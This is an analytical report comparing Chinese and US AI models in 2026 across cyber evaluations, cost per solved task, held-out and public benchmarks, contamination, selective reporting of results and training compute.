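| ExploitBench: tasks on which the model reached the highest level, out of 41 | 0 | Not reported | 20 on average |

The models' success rates on each step could differ only slightly. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, an average of 17 steps would mean K3 gets past each step 96% of the time and finishes 25% of its runs. An average of 28.5 steps would mean 99.3% per step and 80% of runs finished. The testers saw fewer complete runs than that, but ten runs are too few to rule these rates out.

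GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the assumption of equal steps as well. It kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). That looks more like a single obstacle than an accumulation of small errors. UK AISI says it can't tell from these results whether a model stalls because it lacks a particular cyber skill or because it can't sustain a long plan.

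These results don't support a general conclusion about K3, partly because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the agencies could run. With one success in ten runs, K3's true completion rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The limit of 100 million tokens per run could also lower the score of a model that uses many tokens per step. The agencies switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest. The network had no defenders, and models lost no points for setting off alarms.

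UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, based on tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It had not yet tested K3. On short cyber tasks GLM-5.2 was about four months behind, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

V4 Pro showed a similar pattern. It matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older, on the short tasks, but got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even at release. UK AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the longer lags on The Last Ones as weaker evidence. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

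The four-to-seven-month estimate reflects how quickly Chinese models reached the US level of late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, so Chinese models could take longer to match them. On ExploitBench, CAISI measured 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, both released in April. K3 scored lower than both in a later round in July. GLM-5.2 was tested in both rounds and scored 21.4% and 24%, which suggests that the test conditions differed slightly.

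One later result suggests that Chinese labs are closing this gap too. Anthropic tested models on 100 randomly chosen tasks from an internal exploit benchmark, and Willison quoted the findings in September. GLM-5.3, which came out about four months after Mythos Preview, fully succeeded in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never fully succeeded. However, success rates this low depend on very few tasks, and the test covers only one kind of exploit.

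### What does a solved task cost?

A model with a lower price per token can cost more per solved task. Suppose one model costs $2 per million tokens, uses 3 million tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Another costs $5 per million tokens, uses 1 million and succeeds 80% of the time. An attempt costs $6 with the first model and $5 with the second. Counting failed attempts, the average cost per solved task is $12 with the first and $6.25 with the second, excluding the cost of checking the results.

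Token use matters especially for agents because the harness normally resends the history of the task to the model on every turn. If each turn adds the same amount of text, the total the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, so a job with 83 turns involves reading about 2.7 times as much text as one with 50. Developers charge less for text the model has read before, and a harness can shorten the history, but these measures only reduce the problem.

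K3 cost an average of $10.57 per task on AA-Briefcase, about ten times as much as K2.6. It wrote 120,000 tokens per task, which cost $1.80 at Moonshot's price of $15 per million. Almost all of the remaining $8.77 must have gone on reading input, even though Moonshot discounts repeated text by 90%.

CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only US model it found with similar ability and a similar price per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more across the seven. CAISI used April prices, when V4 Pro cost 23% less for output and 81% less for repeated input, but more than twice as much for new input. If output made up most of the cost on the benchmark where V4 Pro was 41% more expensive, V4 Pro must have produced about 1.8 times as much output as GPT-5.4 mini.

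UK AISI found much larger savings on its cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. V4 Pro cost $0.28, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. UK AISI used advertised prices, and its price for V4 Pro was lower than CAISI's. It also compared the Chinese models with older US models of similar cyber ability, whereas CAISI chose a small, cheap US model. These differences explain much of the two agencies' disagreement about V4 Pro.

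The two agencies counted only tasks that both models solved. This makes the comparison of token use fair, but it leaves out the tokens each model uses on tasks it fails. If the Chinese model fails more often, the true saving is smaller.

Artificial Analysis counts the cost of all tasks in its index, solved or not. Its figures from the second half of July show Chinese models at both ends of the price range.

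| Model | Index score, July 2026 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | $0.94 |
| Grok 4.5 (high effort) | 54 | $0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | $0.21 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | $0.26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 31 July update | 50 | About $0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro preview | 44 | $0.04 |

GLM-5.2 had been the cheapest model at its level, but Artificial Analysis noted that two US models with the same score had undercut it the week before. K3 cost almost as much as Sol and three times as much as Grok 4.5, which scored 3 points lower. Only DeepSeek was far cheaper than US models of similar ability. Its V4 Flash cost about a seventh as much as GPT-5.6 Luna and scored 1 point lower.

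By mid-October, on version 4.3.2, K3 had become expensive for its score. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs Kimi K3* lists K3 at 44 points and $2.00 per task, and GPT-6 Astra at low effort at 46 points and $0.82. Running K3 at lower effort didn't make it competitive, because its score fell to 30 and a task still cost $1.15.

OpenAI achieved this partly by making Astra use fewer tokens. In coding tests in September, Astra at maximum effort used a third as many tokens per task as GPT-5.6 Sol and cost about 15% more, according to Artificial Analysis. Its average token must therefore have cost around three and a half times as much, so a buyer comparing only token prices would have expected a far larger bill.

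Moonshot responded by pricing K3.1 Pro a third below K3, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol has the same prices, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token, according to Willison. Moonshot also offers a version of K3.1 Pro that is two to three times as fast and costs twice as much for most tokens. Despite its lower token prices, K3.1 Pro may not finish a job more cheaply than Opus 5.5, because it may need more turns. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models held most of the positions where no other model was both better and cheaper per task.

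### What users report

Users' reports are weaker evidence than tests, because people choose their own tasks and settings and are more likely to write when something goes wrong. *别再问追没追上* (王零壹, 2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, collects such reports from Reddit, GitHub and Hugging Face up to early June. It concludes that Chinese models are close to US ones on short tasks but less stable in long jobs with several tools. It also describes models getting stuck in loops or clicking in the wrong place when they operate a screen. The reports come mostly from individual developers, because 王零壹 could see little of what happens inside Chinese companies.

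Users disagreed even about the same family of models. One found a Qwen model running on his own computer about 95% as good as Claude, though wordier and in need of clearer instructions. Others said Qwen was nowhere near as good as Claude on complex jobs. Many of the reports concern small Qwen models, so they are weak evidence of how flagships such as K3 perform.

Some failures came from the software around the model. In one case, a program for running open-weight models cut the number 50306 to 503 while passing on a tool call. In another, the software failed to detect the model's correct tool call. One user gave a Qwen model a context window of 32,000 tokens, and it lost track of its working folder when the history had to be shortened. With 128,000 tokens, it finished the same job in one attempt.

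Faults like these matter particularly for open-weight models because each host chooses its own software and settings, so two customers using the same Chinese model through different hosts may get different results. Artificial Analysis began measuring this in August with an index of how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each host preserves.

The essay estimated that Chinese models would take another one to two years to catch up in complex, long-running coding work. K3 came out 38 days after the essay was published and beat every US model on SWE Marathon in Moonshot's results, so the forecast was probably too pessimistic about Chinese models' ability to complete such work. K3's hour-long tasks and high turn counts suggest that they are taking longer to catch up in efficiency.

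## Do the results hold on tests the developers have not seen?

Chinese models fall much further behind US ones on some tests that their developers couldn't study in advance. GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public, but by 36 points on PortBench, whose tasks CAISI keeps private. A small US model, GPT-5.4 mini, did about as badly on PortBench as the Chinese flagships. But a Chinese model, Kimi K3, came first in July 2026 on AutomationBench-AA, a private test of business workflows.

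A benchmark is held out if its tasks aren't public. Developers can't train on those tasks, so a good score has to come from skills learned elsewhere. A bad score is harder to interpret because held-out tests often also differ from public ones in difficulty and the kind of work they require.

### PortBench

In PortBench, a model receives a working command-line program and has to write a program in another language that does the same thing. Hidden tests then check the new program's behaviour.

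Suppose the original program sorts the lines of a file, puts blank lines last, and ignores capitalization unless the user adds an option. The model has to discover these details by reading the old code and trying it out. If its version handles ordinary files correctly but misses the rule about blank lines, it fails every hidden test that includes a blank line. GLM-5.2's 41.7% is the share of hidden tests it passed, not the share of programs it finished.

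The table combines results from CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 in July.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 89.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 43.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
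| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

The 36-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 is too large to be due to chance, since its standard error is about 5 points. The 2-point gap between the two Chinese models is well within the margin of error.

The US models also rank differently on the two tests. Opus 4.8 scored 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but less than 1 point higher on PortBench. It also beat GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and lost to it by 17 on the private one. GPT-5.4 mini scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both tests, so a large drop from one test to the other doesn't prove that a Chinese lab did something unusual in training. Both models may just be weaker than GPT-5.5 at something SWE-bench Verified hardly measures.

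### Other tests with hidden or new tasks

ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the model has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. CAISI used the semi-private set, which a few outside parties may have seen. V4 Pro scored 33 points below GPT-5.5 and 17 points below Opus 4.6, and the gaps on PortBench were about the same.

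FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of which Epoch AI keeps unpublished. In Epoch's early results in July, Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, as scaling01 reported. In an earlier comparison, Chinese open-weight models were also about seven months behind on the first three of the benchmark's four tiers, according to Aigazine's *Chinese AI models trail frontier systems by 7 months on math benchmarks*, a second-hand account of Epoch's data. Chinese and US models are nearly level on the high-school competitions in CAISI's suite, but FrontierMath is far harder, so the larger gap may have little to do with its problems being unpublished. FrontierMath is also not fully held-out for every US lab, because OpenAI commissioned most of the original problems and had access to them.

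A newly written test avoids part of the contamination problem, because developers couldn't have trained for it before it existed. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in late October 2026, after the models compared below were released. Its 132 private tasks come from open-source projects, and changes are graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept them. A change that fails any essential check scores zero, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

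Claude Opus 5.5 led, and the models below it scored close together. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5% and GPT-6 Luna 25.2%. The two Chinese models, V4.1 Flash and K3.1 Pro, thus matched Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced as its new flagship a month earlier. K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, far ahead of V4.1 Flash, but scored slightly lower than V4.1 Flash on this test. Strong results in terminal work therefore seem to be a poor guide to whether a maintainer would accept a model's code.

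### Did private tests widen the Artificial Analysis gap?

FrontierCode 2.0 is part of version 5 of the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released on 27 October. Private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the index. Their share was 40% before version 4.3, according to the changelog that The Code reprinted. With version 5, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12.

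Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions, while K3.1 Pro fell from 55 to 46. Fable 5.2's score of 65 in November was therefore a real 7-point advance over Opus 5.5, not an effect of the new tests. ITHome concluded that the private questions had removed gains that developers had made by optimising for public question banks.

Judging by the weights, this probably explains less than half of the gap. Each test contributes its weight times the score difference. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 reasoning and knowledge questions, has a weight of 10%, and Opus 5.5 beat K3.1 Pro on it by 31 points (68% to 37%), so it adds 3.1 points to the gap. Terminal-Bench-Science adds almost 4 more. Neither seems to be private, because five other tests make up exactly 60% of the index: AA-Briefcase, AutomationBench-AA, FrontierCode 2.0, AA-Omniscience and a subset of the physics test CritPt.

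So about 7 of the 12 points come from two public tests of science and academic knowledge, which together make up a quarter of the total weight. The private tests make up more than half of the weight but contribute only about 5 points.

### Contamination

SWE-bench Verified is especially open to contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in training data. Its problems come from public software projects whose fixes are online. OpenAI, which developed the benchmark, later audited it and found that models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also found broken tasks, such as ones whose tests reject a correct solution, in both SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

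Contamination raises scores and broken tasks lower them, but they distort results more when they occur together. Suppose a test accepts only a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentions. A model that solves the problem from scratch will probably choose another name and fail, while one that has memorized the original fix will pass. When the best scores are close to the maximum, a few tasks like this can decide which model ranks first.

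This could help explain why Opus 4.8 gained 8 points on SWE-bench Verified but made no progress on PortBench, though better training on bug fixes could too. The mathematics tests in CAISI's suite have a similar weakness, because they are based on competitions from 2024 and 2025 and the 2026 models of both countries may have been trained on the questions.

CAISI calls PortBench uncontaminated, but doesn't measure how much contamination raised GLM-5.2's scores on other tests. Comparing the model's scores on PortBench and SWE-benchVerified can't measure this either, because fixing a bug and writing a whole program require different skills. A better experiment would give one model bug reports filed before and after its training ended, matched for difficulty. Lower scores on the later reports would be good evidence of contamination.

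### Training for known benchmarks

A lab can also raise its score by training on many similar tasks, without seeing the answers. The slang term for this is "benchmaxxing". Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, uses it only for models whose real-world performance is meaningfully worse than their scores. He doesn't think GLM-5.3 is a serious case by that definition. He considers its published scores real, though he thinks the model is probably narrower than its best US rivals.

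His explanation is that OpenAI and Anthropic have to satisfy customers with many different uses for their models, while a company still building its customer base can concentrate on the most valuable uses. Z.ai's flagships also don't process images, which leaves one less skill to balance in post-training. Lambert says that subtle forms of training for benchmarks are standard in the industry, and that Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have mixed reputations despite excellent scores. He wrote this on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, before he could test the weights at length, so his assessment is an expert's reading of the launch figures rather than an independent result.

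Z.ai's cybersecurity results fit his view. Its GLM-5.3 roughly matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether models can detect vulnerabilities, scoring 84.5% to Mythos 5's 83.8%. But it trailed on ExploitBench, which requires working attacks, by 54.4% to 78.0%. In a six-hour run on another test, ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

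GLM-5.2 had scored 21% to 24% on ExploitBench in government tests. Even allowing for different test conditions, GLM-5.3's 54.4% two months later is a large gain. Some of it may come from training for this kind of test, but the gain is at least partly real, because GLM-5.3 also succeeded at tasks in Anthropic's private exploit test that GLM-5.2 never completed.

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. This appears to be the figure that Tom's Hardware presented as a gap in general intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5. A cyber result shouldn't count as evidence of GLM-5.3's overall lag.

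### Choosing which results to publish

In its technical report, DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released about two months earlier. CAISI rated it level overall with the much older GPT-5. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests, as CAISI's scores show.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 92% | 97% | −5 points |
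| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% | −2 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91% | 90% | 1 point |
| SWE-bench Verified | 79% | 74% | 5 points |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 46% | 32% | 14 points |
| PortBench | 60% | 44% | 16 points |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 63% | 46% | 17 points |

In science and mathematics, CAISI's results support DeepSeek's claim that V4 Pro is roughly as good as Opus 4.6. The three tests with the widest gaps don't appear in DeepSeek's report, though DeepSeek had no way to run one of them, PortBench. CAISI's chart of the disagreement is also selective. It shows the benchmarks DeepSeek reported beside only those CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed, but CAISI's eight-month estimate uses the whole suite.

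Moonshot published far more results for Kimi K3, but they cover some subjects much better than others. By scaling01's count, the 35 benchmarks include 12 on vision, 12 on agentic tasks, 8 on coding and only 3 on reasoning and knowledge. None tests long documents, cybersecurity, biology or how many tokens a model needs. scaling01 also found no serious mathematics benchmark among them, and K3 turned out to be weak on FrontierMath.

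K3's wins over Opus 4.8 on 30 of these benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of which model is better overall. If two equally good models each win 35 of 70 benchmarks, the developer of one can publish 30 of its wins and 5 of its losses, and its model will seem to dominate. But Moonshot can't have removed every unfavourable result, because K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35.

### Saturation

Public tests may also show small gaps because they have become too easy. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September because the best models had saturated it. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so one fixed set of benchmarks can't fairly compare old and new models.

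If saturation alone explained the difference between tests, comparing odds instead of percentages should remove most of it. The table shows GPT-5.5's odds divided by V4 Pro's, calculated from their average scores.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 70.5% | 32% (CAISI's estimate) | 5.1 |
| PortBench | Private | 78.0% | 43.8% | 4.5 |
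| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 95.5% | 90.4% | 2.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81.0% | 73.6% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience | Public | 79.0% | 73.5% | 1.4 |

Saturation hides part of the gap on GPQA Diamond, where a 5-point lead means the higher-scoring model has more than twice the odds of answering a question correctly. Saturation can't explain the result on FrontierScience, where both models still had plenty of room to improve.

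Broken tasks may make a score of 100% impossible on SWE-bench Verified. If no model could earn the last 10 points, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 2.0, still less than half the ratio on PortBench. Mythos Preview scored 89.6%, so the unreachable share can't be much larger than 10 points. Saturation therefore explains only part of the difference between the two coding tests.

### Are Chinese models worse at unfamiliar tasks?

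The widest gap in that table is on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking challenges that CAISI lists as public, so any lab could have trained on them. The US lead can therefore be large even on public tasks. V4 Pro seems to be weaker at certain kinds of work, whether or not the tasks are secret.

The US lead on PortBench may reflect such a weakness in writing whole programs, since the US lead on ProgramBench in November was similar. Fixing a bug in a large project leaves most of the code in place, while a port has to reproduce every feature.

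A general weakness on unfamiliar tasks is less likely. K3 placed first on AutomationBench-AA and second on AA-Briefcase, both private tests, and V4.1 Flash did well on FrontierCode 2.0 within days of that benchmark's launch. These models are newer than GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, so Chinese models may have improved at unfamiliar tasks since the spring. PortBench scores for K3 or GLM-5.3 would help settle this, but UK AISI and CAISI tested only K3's cyber skills in July.

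### How far can CAISI's results be trusted?

CAISI is not neutral. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, and it is the US AI industry's main point of contact in the government. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying it was clear "that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

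This concern is harder to dismiss because PortBench's tasks are secret. OpenAI could find the broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them, but nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench for similar faults. In its V4 Pro report, CAISI promised an in-depth description of the test, but outsiders would need the tasks to check them. Publishing the tasks would make that possible but would also let developers train on them.

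The harness and token budget could also put some models at a disadvantage. CAISI gives each model a million "weighted tokens" for a PortBench task. It counts output in full, new input at 23% and all input, including repeated text, at 2%. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens and reads 4,000 new ones on each turn, and the harness resends the whole history every time. After 100 turns the agent has used about 890,000 weighted tokens, and it reaches the limit at around turn 107. A model that needs 150 turns would run out of budget before finishing, even if its tokens are cheap enough that a customer would pay for the extra turns.

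CAISI replies that it chose its overall suite before seeing V4 Pro's results. If so, it could not have dropped tests because V4 Pro did well on them, but its original choice could still have favoured subjects in which US models are strong. CAISI also reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on GPQA Diamond, and the scores Z.ai reported on GPQA Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. These checks are good evidence that CAISI ran the models properly, but weak evidence about the harness or the budget, because a model can answer the questions on these tests without using tools over many turns.

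CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. It found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most tests, and that no publicly available attack hijacked GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, which raised GLM-5.2's scores. An agency determined to make Chinese models look bad could easily have left out both the results and the prompt.

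Other evaluators support CAISI's finding that Chinese models lag badly on some tests. K3 scored poorly on ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, in a joint British and American test reported by The Decoder. Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 well behind Mythos 5 on the same benchmark. But CAISI is still the only source for the size of the PortBench gap. An independent lab could check it under a confidentiality agreement by running each model once in CAISI's harness and once in the developer's own.

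## How do Chinese labs stay close with less computing power?

Moonshot used about a sixteenth as much computation to train Kimi K2 Thinking as OpenAI used for GPT-5, by Epoch AI's estimates, yet the model scored only 5 points lower on the ECI. Chinese labs stay close partly by using designs that need less arithmetic per token and partly through heavy post-training. Following US labs also helps, because matching a level of ability another lab has reached takes much less computation than reaching it first. But Chinese labs still rely on American chips, and in November 2026 the US government moved to restrict rented capacity abroad, an important source of them.

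### How large is the difference?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Epoch AI labels each of its estimates confident, likely or speculative. The table gives these estimates in units of 10^24 (a trillion trillion) operations.

| Model | Release | Training compute (10^24 operations) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 | Confident | 139.3 |
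| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 350 | Likely | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 4.8 | Likely | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | Likely | 145.1 |

The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. If the true figure is between a third of the estimate and three times it, OpenAI used between 5 and 47 times as much compute as Moonshot. More compute doesn't reliably mean a higher score across labs. xAI used almost eight times as much for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored lower. DeepSeek R1 matched Grok 3 with about 1% of its compute.

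The gap between the two countries' stocks of chips is smaller than that, but still large. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch's figures imply that at the end of 2025 China's chips had the same total speed as roughly 2 million Nvidia H100s. Google alone holds the equivalent of about 5 million, by Epoch's estimate. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

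Comparing only final training runs probably understates the US advantage in computing power, because labs also need compute to test designs and data. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) says the final run may account for a fifth or less of the total compute. A lab with few chips has to choose its experiments more carefully. Qian reports that the shortage leaves researchers in China less free to try new ideas, which makes it harder for Chinese labs to recruit from the US.

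### Running part of the network

Pre-training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, about two to predict the next token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Alibaba trained Qwen3-235B on 36 trillion tokens, with 22 billion parameters active for each token. That comes to 4.8 × 10^24 operations, the same as Epoch's estimate. With all 235 billion parameters active, the total would have been 51 × 10^24, not far below GPT-5's.

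Qwen3 saves this compute because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token only to the highest-scoring experts in each layer. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Including the parts of the network that run for every token, it activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or 3.7%.

Cunningham estimates that K3's pre-training took about 24 × 10^24 operations. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so he assumes 35 trillion tokens, the amount the delivery company Meituan reported for its LongCat 2.0 model. Even if Moonshot used twice as much text, K3 would still have taken less compute than Epoch estimates for GPT-5, which came out 11 months earlier.

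The design has drawbacks. The chips must hold all 2.8 trillion parameters in memory and constantly send tokens to one another, because the experts sit on different chips. A network of the same total size with every parameter active would also normally learn more from the same text, so activating 3.7% of the parameters doesn't give the same result for 3.7% of the compute.

US labs use mixture-of-experts designs too, so the design alone can't explain how Chinese labs keep up. OpenAI used one for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released 11 days after Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking. The two models were trained with almost the same amount of compute, but Alibaba's scored 145.3 on the ECI and OpenAI's scored 139.6. Alibaba may have used its compute better, although OpenAI had little reason to make a free model as strong as it could.

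### Sparse attention and low precision

Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Basic attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. A text of a million tokens requires about 500 billion comparisons.

With sparse attention, a step that needs less computing power first picks out the earlier tokens that are likely to matter. If it picks 2,000 for each token, only about 2 billion full comparisons remain. Meituan used a form of sparse attention in LongCat 2.0. The method saves little computing on short prompts but a lot on agents' long histories. However, the model may miss something important in the text it skips.

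Labs can also store numbers less precisely. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, while an 8-bit number can take only 256. DeepSeek trains its models in an 8-bit format called FP8, according to Cunningham. This halves the memory each number takes up, and chips can usually perform about twice as many operations per second. Rounding errors are larger, so labs typically keep the most sensitive calculations at higher precision. Lower precision lets a lab finish the same training run with fewer chips or in less time, but it doesn't change the number of operations, so the gain doesn't appear in Epoch's figures.

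### Learning from checked attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model practises in environments, each containing a task, the tools for doing it and a program that checks the result. Suppose a model attempts a bug fix 16 times and four attempts pass the project's tests. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in those four attempts more likely and those in the other 12 less likely. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The lab therefore needs a steady supply of tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

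Post-training can raise scores a lot without a new pre-training run. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gained 6 ECI points between April and July 2025, equal to about five months of progress at the pace scaling01 measured for OpenAI's models. Epoch lists the same training compute for both versions, so the extra training was either small or missing from the estimate. DeepSeek did not change the design or size of V4 Flash in its July 2026 update, but says additional post-training put it well ahead of the larger V4 Pro preview on several coding and agent benchmarks.

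This work also suits labs with weaker chips. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which separate copies of the model can do independently. In pre-training, thousands of chips have to exchange updates continuously, so one slow or broken machine can hold up the rest.

But post-training is starting to need a lot of compute too. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about 5% of their compute on post-training in early 2024, and projects 55% for late 2026, according to Qian. It projects that pre-training's share will fall from 67% to 7% over the same period. If further gains require many more attempts, the labs with the most chips will have an advantage.

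### Two routes to a similar score

In August 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis index by different methods. Moonshot built a much larger model, Kimi K3, which Interconnects calls "more of a pretraining masterpiece". To make GLM-5.3, Z.ai kept the 750-billion-parameter base model of GLM-5.2 and trained it on more environments and more varied tasks, with more compute. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2, while Moonshot took about six months to get from Kimi K2.5 to K3.

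Z.ai's route is quicker and easier to follow without a large, tightly connected cluster. But it depends on a good base model, and Interconnects suspects it produced a narrower model than the best US ones. Moonshot's route costs more at the start but leaves more room for post-training later. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher than K3 on the October version of the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot's main change was more post-training.

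Z.ai is now following Moonshot towards larger models, with a design of roughly 3 trillion parameters for GLM-5.5. But it also claims that a new design lets the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion, according to The Business Times. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai may need the larger model less than its plans suggest.

### The market in training environments

Environments take a lot of work to build. Someone has to find a realistic task, set up the software it needs and write a checker that accepts every good solution and can't be tricked into accepting a bad one. Chinese labs buy some of their environments. Interconnects reports, from sources and industry rumours, that American data companies are selling to Chinese labs and driving the growth of China's data industry. Qian says that industry is at a very early stage and that Chinese labs still buy specialised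 training data.

Some Chinese labs may be buying the same training environments as US labs, then releasing the models trained in them sooner. That could help explain why they are closer to US labs in coding than in scientific work, since a popular environment would improve models in both countries on the same tasks. Nobody has published reliable figures on the size of this trade, and Interconnects says its estimates of the market's scale and effect are very uncertain.

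To be competitive, a lab that buys training environments must still run huge numbers of attempts, mix different kinds of task and keep gains in one skill from damaging another. Interconnects argues that a lab can't copy these abilities through distillation (training on another model's answers), and that distillation therefore contributed less to Z.ai's success than many people assume.

### Why it takes less compute to follow

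Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If the fall is threefold, a level that takes 90 units of compute this year will take 30 next year and 10 the year after. Epoch AI has estimated that the fall is about threefold to sixfold a year. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, estimated that it is 16-fold to 60-fold a year for matching a level that another model has already reached.

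Catch-up estimates are higher partly because the first model to reach a level is rarely efficient. Its developer wants the best model possible and will use a lot of compute for a small improvement. Followers know that the level is reachable and often have a good idea which methods work, so they can skip many failed experiments. They can also use published research, purchased environments and the leader's outputs. Catch-up estimates are also usually based on whichever of many later models used the least compute, so they reflect the most efficient lab.

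Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5's ECI score in April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 came out. If Moonshot trained it with the same amount of compute as K2 Thinking, the compute needed to reach GPT-5's score fell 16-fold in those eight months, or about 60-fold a year. If K2.6 took three times as much compute as K2 Thinking, the rate was about 12-fold a year. At a rate of three- to sixfold a year, a 16-fold fall would have taken 1.5 to 2.5 years.

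Such rates reflect differences in efficiency between labs as well as progress over time. DeepSeek R1 reached Grok 3's level with about 1% of the compute. It came out four weeks earlier, so later inventions can't explain the difference; DeepSeek was much more efficient than xAI. The rates may also be too high if the follower's model is weaker at work that the index doesn't cover.

A lab that needs little computing power to catch up can't necessarily take the lead with as little. Once it reaches the frontier, it has nobody to follow and must spend computing power on its own failed experiments. This may be one reason Chinese labs have stayed months behind US labs on Epoch's index.

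### Where the American chips come from

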